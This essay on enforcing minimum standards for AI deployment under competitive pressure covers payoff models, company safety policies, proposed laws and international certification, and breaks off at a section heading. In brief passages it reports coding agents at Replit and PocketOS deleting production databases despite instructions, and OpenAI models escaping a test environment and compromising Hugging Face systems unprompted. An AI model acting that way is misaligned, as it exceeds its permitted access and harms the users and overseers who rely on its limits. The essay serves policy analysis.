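# Enforcing minimum standards for AI deployment when restraint costs market share

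## What a minimum standard is, and why keeping it alone can be costly

An AI agent is a software system that takes actions for its user, such as sending messages, running code or paying bills, rather than only answering questions. A company that sells an agent has to decide how much it may do before a person checks. One possible rule is that an agent must get a human's approval before it spends money or deletes data. Building this step into the product gives customers some protection against an expensive mistake, but it also slows the product down, so a rival that skips the step can offer a faster one. People who work on labour and environmental policy have long asked whether a rule can last under that sort of competition, and the question is now being asked about AI.

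Singapore already has official guidance close to the approval rule. Its digital ministry, MDDI, notes in *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* that because agents can update a customer database or make a payment, they may do either wrongly or without authority. IMDA, the government agency that produced the framework, asks organisations to set checkpoints that require human approval, such as before high-stakes or irreversible actions, and to audit regularly whether that oversight still works.

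### The terms

A minimum standard, or floor, is a requirement that every seller in a market must meet and may exceed. In the model from *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025), a regulator sets a minimum level of safety, and a developer may choose any level at or above it. The approval rule is an autonomy standard, a rule on what an agent may do without a human's approval. It becomes a minimum standard once it binds every seller in the market.

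A company practises unilateral restraint when it adopts the rule whether or not its rivals do. A company makes a conditional commitment when it promises to keep the rule only as long as its rivals keep it. A harmonised floor is a minimum standard that several countries have adopted.

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes competition both between companies and between countries. A company that delays a release for extra testing risks losing market share to a less cautious competitor. A government that regards AI as strategically important may hesitate to slow its own developers if it thinks other governments will not do the same, and companies may relocate to escape stricter rules. A national law can address competition between companies within one market because it can bind them all. A harmonised minimum standard is meant to address competition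 between countries, since no national law can bind another government.

A written rule may also fail in practice. Nolan (2025) reported in *Fortune* that a coding agent from the software company Replit had deleted a live database during a code freeze, despite explicit instructions not to proceed without human approval. In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the whole production database of PocketOS, a rental management platform, along with every backup. The deletion took nine seconds and the outage lasted 30 hours, according to the OECD incident entry *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). Chandler (2026), in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*, reported that this agent had been instructed not to run destructive or irreversible commands unless someone explicitly asked for them. Both agents had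 something like the approval rule in their instructions, but enforcing it in practice would mean blocking the command until a person approves it.

A safeguard that requires human approval still depends on the person giving it. MDDI warns of automation bias, the tendency to over-trust a system that has performed reliably before, so an approver may click without reading. Users may also turn the safeguard off. Adversa AI, a security vendor with an interest in the subject, describes coding agents that issue dozens of commands a minute. Each command brings an approval prompt that breaks the user's concentration, until people switch the prompts off. Adversa AI counts nine public cases of destroyed data between June 2025 and July 2026, and estimates that users who disabled the safeguards account for perhaps half of them.

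### Two sellers

That irritation gives a seller a reason to drop the rule. In an invented example, two sellers offer similar agents and each earns 50. Keeping the approval step costs a seller 5. A seller that drops it takes 20 in business from a rival that keeps it, but its agents cause more accidents, which cost the seller 10.

If both keep the rule, each earns 50 − 5 = 45. If only one drops it, that seller earns 50 + 20 − 10 = 60, and the other earns 50 − 5 − 20 = 25. If both drop it, no business moves, both pay for their accidents, and each earns 50 − 10 = 40. The table shows one seller's earnings, and the other seller's table is identical.

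| | Rival keeps the rule | Rival drops the rule |
|---|---|---|
| **Seller keeps the rule** | 45 | 25 |
| **Seller drops the rule** | 60 | 40 |

Dropping the rule raises a seller's earnings from 45 to 60 if its rival keeps the rule, and from 25 to 40 if its rival has dropped it. Since the gain is 15 either way, both sellers drop the rule, and each earns 40 instead of the 45 it would have earned if both had kept it. Neither can fix this alone, because a seller that returns to the rule while its rival doesn't will earn only 25. Economists call it a race to the bottom when competitors lower their standards in response to one another until all are lower than most of them would choose.

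Askell, Brundage and Hadfield gave an early statement of this problem for AI in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). All three worked at OpenAI, which summarised the worry in *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019) as companies under-investing in safety under competitive pressure. Their paper has the same table with letters in place of numbers, but it is about the speed of development and assumes at least a moderate advantage to being first. They concede that this advantage may not exist, since a latecomer can learn from the leader's research and enter a market with clearer rules.

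Askell and colleagues list five conditions that make cooperation more likely. Four change the payoffs in the table: a higher reward when both sellers keep the rule, a smaller loss for a seller that keeps it alone, a smaller gain for a seller that drops it alone, and a worse result when both drop it. The fifth is trust that the rival will cooperate. With the numbers above, trust makes no difference in a single round, because a seller certain that its rival will keep the rule still gains 15 by dropping it.

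They also ask why drug companies, which have every reason to hurry, do not race to the bottom on safety. They answer that regulation, liability, self-regulation and market pressure together penalize drug companies for safety failures, which raises the bottom to a level that regulators and consumers accept. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, repeat the comparison and judge that AI mostly lacks these mechanisms. However, Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, notes that the European Union's AI Act already raises the minimum standard for developers of the most powerful general-purpose models by requiring them to evaluate those models, reduce their risks and report on them.

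### Changing the numbers

The 15 is a sum of three parts:

gain from dropping the rule = approval cost saved + business won − accident cost = 5 + 20 − 10 = 15

Suppose customers hardly care about the approval step, so only 3 of business moves. The gain from dropping the rule is then 5 + 3 − 10 = −2, and a seller that drops it while its rival keeps it sees its earnings fall from 45 to 43. Each seller earns more by keeping the rule, whatever its rival does, so no law is needed. With the other numbers unchanged, dropping the rule is profitable only if more than 5 of business moves.

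If the shift is 20 again but accidents cost the seller only 3, both sellers earn 47 when they both drop the rule and 45 when they both keep it, so they no longer have a common interest in keeping it. If the accidents still do 10 of damage, the other 7 falls on outsiders, and only they want the rule. Askell and colleagues illustrate this kind of harm with a 2018 recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagens over a brake fault, which endangered pedestrians and other drivers as well as the buyers.

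Courts can make the seller bear more of the cost of accidents, but the amount matters. Raising the seller's accident cost from 3 to 10 makes both sellers want a rule that both keep, but each still gains 15 by dropping it. Keeping the rule pays without any further penalty only when accidents cost the seller more than 25. The trap shown in the first table exists when the accident cost is above 5 and below 25.

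A careful seller could also gain business. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models companies that build competing products on one shared language model and pay for their own accidents. Safer products are cheaper to run in this model, so a company that invests in safety can win business from its rivals, and competition generally leads companies to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's combined profit. A minimum standard has an effect only if it is above the safety level that competition already produces, in which case it raises safety and cuts profits. Tsoy assumes that extra safety training never makes the product less useful. That may be reasonable for training an agent to avoid bad advice, but it fits poorly for an approval prompt, which the customer notices every time. Tsoy also leaves out catastrophic risk and assumes perfect enforcement.

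The example is also simplified in that each seller makes its whole product. The PocketOS agent was a Cursor tool running on an Anthropic model. Laufer and colleagues find that a weak floor on the application builder alone can leave the final product less safe than no floor, because the model developer spends less on safety, knowing that the builder must make up the difference to comply. Suitable floors on both companies avoid this and can leave both better off, because each can count on the other to do its share. Tsoy finds no such backfiring, and attributes the difference to how Laufer and colleagues model costs and to their leaving out competition between application builders. The effect is therefore not general, but it is worth checking for when deciding which companies a rule should bind.

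### When the sellers meet again

Real companies compete year after year, which makes the rule easier to keep. A seller that drops the rule gains 15 in the first year. Its rival then drops the rule too, and from then on both earn 40 a year instead of 45, so three years of lower earnings cancel the gain. Two sellers can keep the rule without any law if they expect to compete for much longer than that and care about later earnings nearly as much as present ones. But if the rival takes two years to notice, the seller that dropped it gains 30, which takes six years of lower earnings to cancel.

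*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) updates the 2019 argument with a much richer model. Two firms choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a fixed pace. Once the leading firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits, including the careful firm's. When the risk is low, only racing can last. When it is high, mutual restraint can last, but a race in which both firms always develop at full speed cannot. At intermediate levels of risk, either can last.

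The boundaries are (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) and (1 − *g*)*α*, where *α* is the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profit, *β* is the rate at which its rival's progress lowers it, and *g* is the pace of safety research as a share of top development speed. In one of the paper's illustrations, *α* is 2, *β* is 1 and *g* is one half, so the boundaries are 0.5 and 1. The risk, expressed as an equivalent constant rate of disaster, is 0.9. Both firms would do better under mutual restraint, but unilateral restraint slightly lowers a firm's return. A firm with a small lead that slows down until a determined racer catches up gets 0.3396 for each unit of its starting profit, against 0.3448 if it races from the start. Here too, the longer a firm can hide its progress, the harder restraint is to sustain.

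### What enforcement needs

Where repetition is not enough to make sellers keep the rule, a penalty can be. It deters a seller when the expected penalty, which is the chance of detection multiplied by the fine, exceeds the 15 the seller gains by dropping the rule. If the chance of detection is one in four, the fine must exceed 60, which is everything the cheating seller earns. If the chance falls to one in ten, the fine must exceed 150. If accidents cost the seller 3 instead of 10, the gain from dropping the rule rises to 22, and the fine must exceed 88 at a one in four chance of detection.

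A company cannot lose more than it is able to pay, which limits how much fines of that size can deter. Askell and colleagues mention this limit when discussing liability for catastrophes. Better detection allows a smaller fine. If the chance of being caught is one in two, a fine just above 30 is enough. In the original example, both sellers should welcome a penalty that works, because neither would ever pay it and each would earn 45 instead of 40. Each could therefore contribute up to 5 towards inspection without being worse off than now.

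This arithmetic depends on numbers that someone has to find. The 20 stands for the business a cautious AI company loses or, for countries, any investment that those with strict labour or environmental laws lose to those without. The accident cost stands for who bears the harm, and much of the case for or against any minimum standard depends on that. The one in four stands for the chance that anyone catches an agent spending or deleting without approval. The fine stands for whatever penalty is available, which between countries may be no more than public censure or the loss of trade benefits.

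Some people think a minimum standard will hold only if a rule binds every developer to it. Others think markets and voluntary pledges can raise standards without such a rule. A third group would rather have no minimum standards, partly because they fear the rules would end up protecting the companies they were meant to restrain.

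## The case that only rules binding every developer will hold

Some of the fullest statements of this view come from AI companies themselves. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, first published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 as a voluntary plan for managing catastrophic risks from its own systems. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) restates the central promise not to train or deploy a model capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep the risk acceptably low. If the safeguards fell behind the models, the company would have to pause until the safeguards caught up.

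Anthropic dropped that promise on 24 February 2026. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), the company describes the old promise as one it made regardless of what other developers did, and cites a collective action problem as its reason for the change. The new policy lists what Anthropic plans to do whatever its rivals do separately from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company writes of the industry-wide recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

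Anthropic's plans for itself can differ widely from its recommendations for the industry. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since 8 July, covers AI that could replace the few experts able to develop new biological or chemical weapons. For this threat, the company plans to extend its existing protections to more uses and to share what it learns with policymakers. Its much stricter recommendation for the industry is that a developer should make a strong argument that even well-funded attackers will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, whether by using the model or by stealing it.

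In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, GovAI, an AI governance research centre, says it thinks being honest about constraints is better than keeping commitments that a company won't follow in practice. But it also worries that other companies will use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

### The argument, step by step

Anthropic argues that the total risk of catastrophe depends on every developer, and that a developer that paused while others carried on would fall behind. The developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research and its influence over how the technology develops.

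Some invented numbers show why it matters that the risk is shared. Suppose five developers each run some risk *r* of causing a catastrophe in a given year, and the risks are independent. The chance that at least one of them causes a catastrophe is:

total risk = 1 − (1 − *r*₁)(1 − *r*₂)(1 − *r*₃)(1 − *r*₄)(1 − *r*₅)

If each of five developers runs a risk of 1%, the total risk is 4.9%, and one developer cutting its risk to zero only lowers the total to 3.9%. If one of the five is careless and runs a risk of 10%, the total is 13.5%. Even if the other four shut down, the total would still be 10%.

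The argument for binding every developer works for harms that can reach anyone, such as a biological attack, because an attacker can choose the model with the weakest safeguards. It is much weaker for harms like a coding agent deleting its customer's database. A seller that keeps an approval step before deletions protects its own customers even if no rival does the same. For accidents like that, the case for a binding rule has to rest on the business a careful seller loses and on any harm to outsiders.

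How far a developer falls behind depends on how long it pauses. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) models a rule under which a company must wait before using each new model for its own AI research. It estimates that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, by 37 days. The delay is short because research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse. If the figures also hold for one company acting alone, a 14-day wait would put it about a month behind, which would be a setback but hardly ruinous. The old promise was riskier for Anthropic because it set no limit on how long a pause might last.

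Safety measures can also add daily costs even when they don't require a pause. OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

The claim that careless developers set the pace assumes they are close to the leader. A careless developer two years behind doesn't force the leader to hurry, and the leader can spend some of those two years on safety. Anthropic seems to accept this, since it still promises to delay in some cases when it has a clear lead.

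Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has given reasons to doubt the strongest form of the last step. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that slowing down made little sense in 2023 because researchers couldn't learn much about controlling AI from the weak models of the time, whereas current models are an "almost endless gold mine" of insight. A company that stopped at today's models would therefore still have plenty to study for a while. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that a responsible company can get its rivals to raise their standards, and that this still works to some extent when the company isn't in the lead. A company that paused would probably lose its influence gradually, along with the revenue that pays for its research.

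Anthropic also concedes, in both February's version 3.0 of its policy and July's version 3.4, that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen". It therefore gave up its promise because of a forecast. The forecast may well be right, and a company that expects to break a promise does better to withdraw it openly beforehand. But the policy is evidence of what Anthropic expects from competition, not evidence that a careful developer has already lost out in this way.

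Anthropic's recommendations include another brief argument for binding every developer. Developers of very capable models need strong security partly because a reckless rival might steal a model and misuse it. Anthropic writes that developers under a credible industry-wide regime would not need to treat each other as such threats. If so, a binding rule would lower the cost of complying with it, at least where the likely thieves are also bound.

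### Promises that depend on rivals

Anthropic replaced the old promise with three conditional commitments, listed in Appendix A of the July policy. The last column of the table is an inference from the wording.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises | What Anthropic has to know |
|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic in the lead:** it has, or is about to have, a highly capable model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor soon will | To delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead | What its competitors have built but not released, and how fast they are progressing |
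| **Competitors have strong safety measures:** there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can argue convincingly that catastrophic risk is contained | To match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and to delay as needed until it does | Who all these competitors are, and how well their safeguards work |
| **General upleveling:** there is strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying anything | How well that safeguard works, and what it costs |

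A model counts as "highly capable" here if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress has doubled in speed for reasons that plausibly include automated research. Both commitments that can delay a model apply only to highly capable models, so they would not require a company to test an ordinary customer-service agent for longer before selling it.

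The commitments also leave out the case that matters most to the argument. Suppose Anthropic and two other developers are level, and one of the others is careless. Anthropic is not in the lead, and it cannot say that every competitor has strong safety measures, so neither commitment to delay applies. Anthropic writes that it would strongly consider pausing in cases the appendix doesn't cover, but that is a statement of intent, which is much weaker than a promise.

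If Anthropic decides to go ahead partly because rivals already impose similar risks, and it judges the industry-wide risk to be high, it must publish what it knows about its competitors' capabilities and safeguards, how that affected its decision, and what it did to encourage regulation. If the comparison with rivals plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body with a role in Anthropic's governance, must also approve. These requirements make the decision more visible and harder to take casually, but they don't prevent it.

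Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. Because the commitments require clear or strong evidence about rivals, uncertainty usually leaves the company free to proceed. The commitments would bind more often if Anthropic had better information about what happens inside those companies.

By contrast, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (version 2, April 2025) starts from safeguards that the company requires of itself and allows it to relax them if a rival releases a dangerous system without comparable protection. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It may then adjust its safeguards in that area only if doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, if it publicly acknowledges the change, and if it keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's and shares information to support that claim.

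Under this clause, the safeguards stay in place when OpenAI doesn't know what its rivals are doing, which is an advantage over Anthropic's approach. But the conditions are weaker than they look. Once a rival has released a dangerous capability with little protection, a second release may add only slightly to the total risk, so the condition about overall risk is easiest to meet when OpenAI would want to use the clause. And the promise to stay more protective than the rival lets the least careful company decide how far the others may lower their safeguards. For example, if OpenAI's safeguards scored 80 and a rival released a model with safeguards scoring 40, OpenAI could drop to 41.

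OpenAI can also take rivals into account without using the clause. When its internal safety group judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers the baseline risk from other companies' models. The clause's special conditions don't apply to that judgement, and OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision.

Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the adjustment clause soon after OpenAI announced it. Coggins, Daniell and colleagues (2025) object more broadly in the title of their paper, *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices*, which examines what the framework requires of OpenAI and what it only allows or encourages.

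The clause's future is unclear. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In 2025 it had written that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached "critical" capability. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* rated a model critical for the first time, for its hacking ability, and still linked to the 2025 announcement. At the end of that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said the company was still working on a framework for its newer training practices.

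### The laws they ask for

If companies weaken their promises when rivals misbehave, the obvious remedy is a law that binds the rivals too. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to back an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They wanted a way to control the speed of the whole field, which no single employer could offer.

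An accident then strengthened the case. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* reports that the company's models broke out of an isolated environment during tests of their hacking ability. They compromised some of OpenAI's research systems and systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, though nobody had instructed them to attack Hugging Face.

On 9 September OpenAI called for mandatory national safety requirements in the United States (Shah, 2026, *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*). *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that its requests included testing protocols, independent assessment, incident reporting and mandatory evaluations before deployment. The duties would depend on what a model can do. OpenAI's reasoning is close to the worry about competitive pressure that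 it published in 2019, though the call may be a reversal in its lobbying, as the headline of Euronews' *OpenAI makes U-turn and calls for binding national AI safety rules* (2026) suggests.

Amodei's September essay set out three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common standards and limits on speed, and finally governments would try to reach agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to the first step. Amodei writes that some coordination between companies is legally difficult and needs government support, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals.

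By November, Amodei wanted legislation. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, quotes his reason: the "defection of one company" could endanger everyone, however careful the others are. The five principles, which apply to the developers of the most advanced models, are:

1. A company assesses the risks each time it starts training a new frontier model or starts using one internally, and it discloses serious incidents.
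2. Government agencies, or organisations they license, test every frontier model. The government can block a release, or stop training and internal use, if the risk to the public is unacceptable.
3. Evaluators work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee, and check that its safety practices are adequate and work as the company describes.
4. A company waits, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before it uses a significantly more capable model to improve later ones. An agency can lengthen the wait.
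5. The law moderates how fast AI capabilities advance across the whole industry.

These would form a minimum standard in the strict sense. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei's view that a federal law should be "a floor rather than a ceiling", with American states free to go further in most areas. Companies would also remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they complied with the law. Mowshowitz agrees on both points, but says that liability, though vital, isn't enough on its own.

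Anthropic's June proposal, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, asked for less than November's principles, which include a waiting period and a limit on the industry's overall speed. Parts of the June proposal, such as publishing a safety framework, were already law in California and New York. Beyond those laws, it called for regular risk reports and independent evaluation. The Decoder reported that developers would have 15 days to report serious security incidents and that the government could block risky models.

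Even these proposals would not bind literally every developer. In its policy, Anthropic wants regulators to spare smaller companies unnecessary paperwork. An analysis in Lawfare describes bills that apply only to companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue, and reports that startups doubt whether this really frees them from the burden. An exemption of this kind is safe as long as small companies cannot build the most dangerous models. If they can, the rule misses the defector that Amodei is worried about. (Amodei also acknowledges that Anthropic's lobbying has drawn accusations of regulatory capture.)

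Most of the proposals concern companies that train models and would not directly require the seller of a coding agent to keep an approval step. OpenAI's autumn proposals on cybersecurity would have governments require not only developers but also the services that run models, the companies that offer AI products, and users to secure the systems they control. That is closer to what a minimum standard for deployed agents would need, but it covers security and barely addresses how much an agent may do without asking.

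### From national to international rules

A national law does not bind foreign developers. Amodei would deal with China mainly by denying it advanced chips, remote use of data centres and access to stolen models, so that American companies can slow down without losing their lead. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026), of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, supports much of the proposed law but doubts that these measures are enough. He thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so he expects an international agreement will be necessary. Both want to bind every developer, but they disagree about how much time safety research needs, and therefore about whether the rules must also cover foreign developers.

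Britain has proposed a diplomatic route. On 30 November 2026 the Prime Minister's Office published *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI*, in which Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain plans to use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a forum of major economies that includes the United States and China, to seek a "Manchester Compact". The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

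*Business Quarter* reported in *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (December 2026) that Burnham wants international principles before a dedicated British law. Waiting makes sense if Britain fears that strict rules at home would drive companies abroad. But principles alone don't change what a government gains from lax rules, and the compact's outline includes no penalty for a country that signs and then does nothing.

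*International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), by Trager, Harack, Reuel and colleagues, proposes trade restrictions on countries that don't hold their AI industries to an agreed standard. Countries would set up an International AI Organization to certify governments that enforce the standard, and each government would regulate its own companies. Countries would then pass laws barring imports of any product whose supply chain includes AI from an uncertified country. They could also stop exporting specialised chips and other inputs to uncertified countries. A country might have to adopt both restrictions to become certified, which would keep members from quietly trading with outsiders.

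Certifying countries has practical advantages. A government already has the legal power to inspect and punish companies on its territory, whereas an international body would have to negotiate for it. Governments may also be more willing to allow foreign inspection of their regulators than of their leading companies' laboratories. Trager and colleagues borrow from existing arrangements. The International Civil Aviation Organization, for example, audits how well governments supervise aviation, and the United States can restrict airlines from countries whose supervision falls short.

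The import ban is a market access condition, and its strength depends on how much of the world market joins. In the earlier example with two sellers, a seller that keeps the approval rule alongside its rival earns 45, and one that drops it alone earns 60. Suppose that dropping the rule also shuts the seller out of a share *m* of its market, and that its earnings shrink in proportion. Dropping the rule then stops paying when:

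60 × (1 − *m*) < 45, or *m* > 25%

If certified countries make up 40% of the market, the seller that drops the rule earns only 36. If they make up 10%, the seller earns 54 and the ban doesn't deter it. A government that wants its companies to sell abroad faces the same calculation, so a certification scheme without the largest markets may achieve little. A small country might also refuse certification because its companies sell mostly at home.

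Border enforcement would be especially hard for AI agents. Customs officers can inspect a car, but an agent may run on a foreign server that customers reach over the internet. A company can also download a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, and build them into a product that looks domestic. Finding uncertified AI in the supply chain of an ordinary product, such as in a washing machine's software, would be even harder. The scheme also covers only civilian AI, so a government could keep developing military systems outside it.

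### What to measure, and who should do it

Under all these proposals, someone must decide whether a model or a country meets the standard. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) complains that no one knows what "pacing" means or how it would work. Leicht expects governments to try it anyway, and warns that without worked-out enforcement mechanisms they will adopt a flawed version.

Anthropic's experience supports the complaint. In February it defined its threshold for automated research as a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 rate, into one. It revised the definition in April and again in July, when it conceded in the changelog that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". It decided, for example, that steady progress should not count even if it would have been far slower without AI's help. A company can settle such a question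 by editing its policy, but if the threshold were set by law, its competitors' lawyers would argue for the other answer.

The waiting period depends on a similar judgement, because it applies only to models with "significantly greater capabilities". A company could release a series of small improvements and argue that none was significant. Lifland estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, even assuming it applied to every small improvement. Amodei had hoped that slowing down as a whole would provide an extra year or two. The waiting period is only one of the five principles, but the remaining time would have to come mostly from the limit on overall speed, where measurement is hardest.

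AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* discusses requiring each company to keep its risk of causing an existential catastrophe below, say, 1% a month. This would reward companies for choosing safer methods even if they are less efficient. But applying the rule depends on a subjective estimate of the risk, which makes it less robust. Lifland would rather cap the computing power companies use for AI research. He still wants governments to be able to block dangerous models, because contested judgements by officials seem better to him than trusting companies to judge themselves.

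The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026) that OpenAI has suggested using perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text, to set limits that the leading companies would adopt together. Perplexity is useful for this because two laboratories can both calculate it. It doesn't measure how dangerous a model is, though, so regulators would still have to decide which safeguards each score requires.

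Who should do the assessing is no more settled. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), an American think tank, marked up OpenAI's first *Democratic governance of frontier AI* paper and found key terms undefined. The paper's central requirement was that CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, evaluate models before release. However, CAISI could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. If the agency lacked the staff or tools to keep up, a developer could therefore wait for the deadline to pass. Amodei's later proposal avoids that weakness by giving the government power to block a model, but it would need capable testers just as much.

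In the same paper, OpenAI assumed that private assessors would do much of the remaining work, in an industry that would have to start from scratch. The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that, with only about five frontier developers to cover, the government could assess them faster and more independently. If companies choose and pay their own private assessors, they can look for the most lenient, which gives assessors an incentive to go easy on them. Anthropic's June proposal includes a system for rating and assigning evaluators to prevent this, according to The Decoder.

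A few assessors have now begun work inside the companies. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, names four organisations in the company's pilot: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. These assessors could eventually supply the knowledge about rivals that Anthropic's conditional commitments need, if they were allowed to share enough of what they see. For now, OpenAI takes part voluntarily and could end the arrangement.

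## The case that markets and voluntary pledges can raise standards

No law required OpenAI to let outside assessors into the company. Two months before OpenAI described its pilot, Amodei had promised that Anthropic would give evaluators roughly an employee's access, and the second of his essays reports that they have since started work. The two rivals adopted a similar, fairly intrusive practice within one autumn. People who trust markets and pledges think this can happen often enough to make a binding rule less urgent, or at least easier to pass later.

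### The race to the top

Anthropic uses the term "race to the top" for a process in which competitors raise their standards because customers, staff or large markets reward it. Amodei says it means showing that a careful practice is workable, and then letting "market-like forces" push other companies to adopt it. He stresses that it does not mean hurrying to build safe AI before somebody else builds the unsafe kind.

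The essay's main example is hiring. Anthropic adopts some responsible practice, X, and becomes known for it. An engineer with several job offers chooses Anthropic partly because of X, and Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down that X was the reason. Once a few candidates have done so, Amodei writes, the other companies almost always become much more interested in X. Customers and journalists sometimes have a similar effect. Publishing safety techniques also helps, because rivals can use them without paying to invent them.

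In the earlier example with two sellers, dropping the approval rule gained a seller 15. Suppose that a seller without the rule also loses recruits worth 18 to a rival that has it. If only one seller drops the rule, its earnings now change by 15 − 18 = −3, so it has no reason to drop the rule. If both have already dropped it, a seller that brings it back gives up 15 but attracts recruits worth 18, for a net gain of 3. Both results require the recruits to be worth more than 15. That could be true in this industry, since companies compete for leading staff with ever-growing pay packages, as Felstead (2026) notes in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*.

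But recruits can only reward a practice that they know and care about. Admitting outside evaluators is probably one such practice. Few engineers will know whether a company's coding agent asks before it deletes a database, and fewer still would turn down a job over it. Customers would have to provide most of the reward for requiring approval, and some of them turn the prompts off. A customer that has just lost its data may well want an agent that blocks deletions, but that demand comes too late to prevent the loss.

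The evidence for the mechanism is mostly Amodei's own account. The essay mentions thousands of candidates but doesn't identify which practices rivals copied or how many there were, and Amodei runs the company whose strategy it defends. The outside evaluators are a better case because anyone can check the dates, but OpenAI had other reasons to act that autumn. Its models had broken into Hugging Face's systems, and the White House had asked the leading companies to hire external auditors. Either could have led OpenAI to act without any pressure from recruits.

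Amodei also concedes that the race to the top works best for the leading company, which has more influence over the others, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field. A company needs a very good model to have this influence, and that model gives its rivals a reason to hurry. Whether the strategy is worthwhile depends on how much Anthropic speeds up its rivals, which is hard to measure. Amodei admits to many mistakes but says that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission, and that its record supports the strategy.

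Outsiders may struggle to judge that record, and recruits and customers can reward the careful company only if they can identify it. An engineer comparing two job offers could read Anthropic's decision in February to drop its promise to pause as a retreat, or as honesty about what one company can do alone.

### Companies that don't follow

Even strong market pressure may not reach every company. Anthropic published its safety framework in September 2023, and Meta published one 17 months later, in February 2025. That is slow in a field where the leading companies release several models a year. It is also unclear whether market pressure led Meta to publish. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Meta and other companies had promised governments that they would publish such frameworks by the next summit, in February 2025. Meta's timing fits that deadline better than a gradual loss of recruits.

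This is the adoption problem: pressure to improve can make many developers safer without making every developer safe enough. It matters a great deal when the harm can reach anyone. In the earlier example, four developers each ran a 1% risk of causing a catastrophe in a year, a careless fifth ran a risk of 10%, and the total was 13.5%. Suppose a race to the top halves the risk at the four careful companies and doesn't touch the fifth:

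total risk = 1 − (0.995)⁴ × 0.90 ≈ 11.8%

Raising only the careless developer to the others' original standard would cut the total to 4.9%. The developer that most needs to change may also feel the least pressure to do so, for instance because its customers care mainly about price.

The problem is milder for a harm like a deleted database, because a careful seller still protects its own customers. The race to the top therefore works best on harms that customers suffer themselves and can trace to the product.

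Standards that companies copied voluntarily can also weaken. GovAI worried that other companies would treat Anthropic's February change as an excuse to loosen their own standards, and a company that adopted a framework to keep up with Anthropic can just as easily weaken that framework after Anthropic weakens its own.

Amodei doesn't present the race to the top as sufficient. The essay calls the race to the bottom "very real" and asks for legislation. That suggests a more modest version of the argument, in which careful companies try out practices that legislators can later require. I think this version holds up better in outline than the more ambitious one. Publishing a safety framework was voluntary in 2023, but California law now requires it, and New York law will from 1 January 2027. Legislators can require a practice more easily when several companies already follow it, because rivals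 can hardly call it impossible.

### Large markets that export their rules

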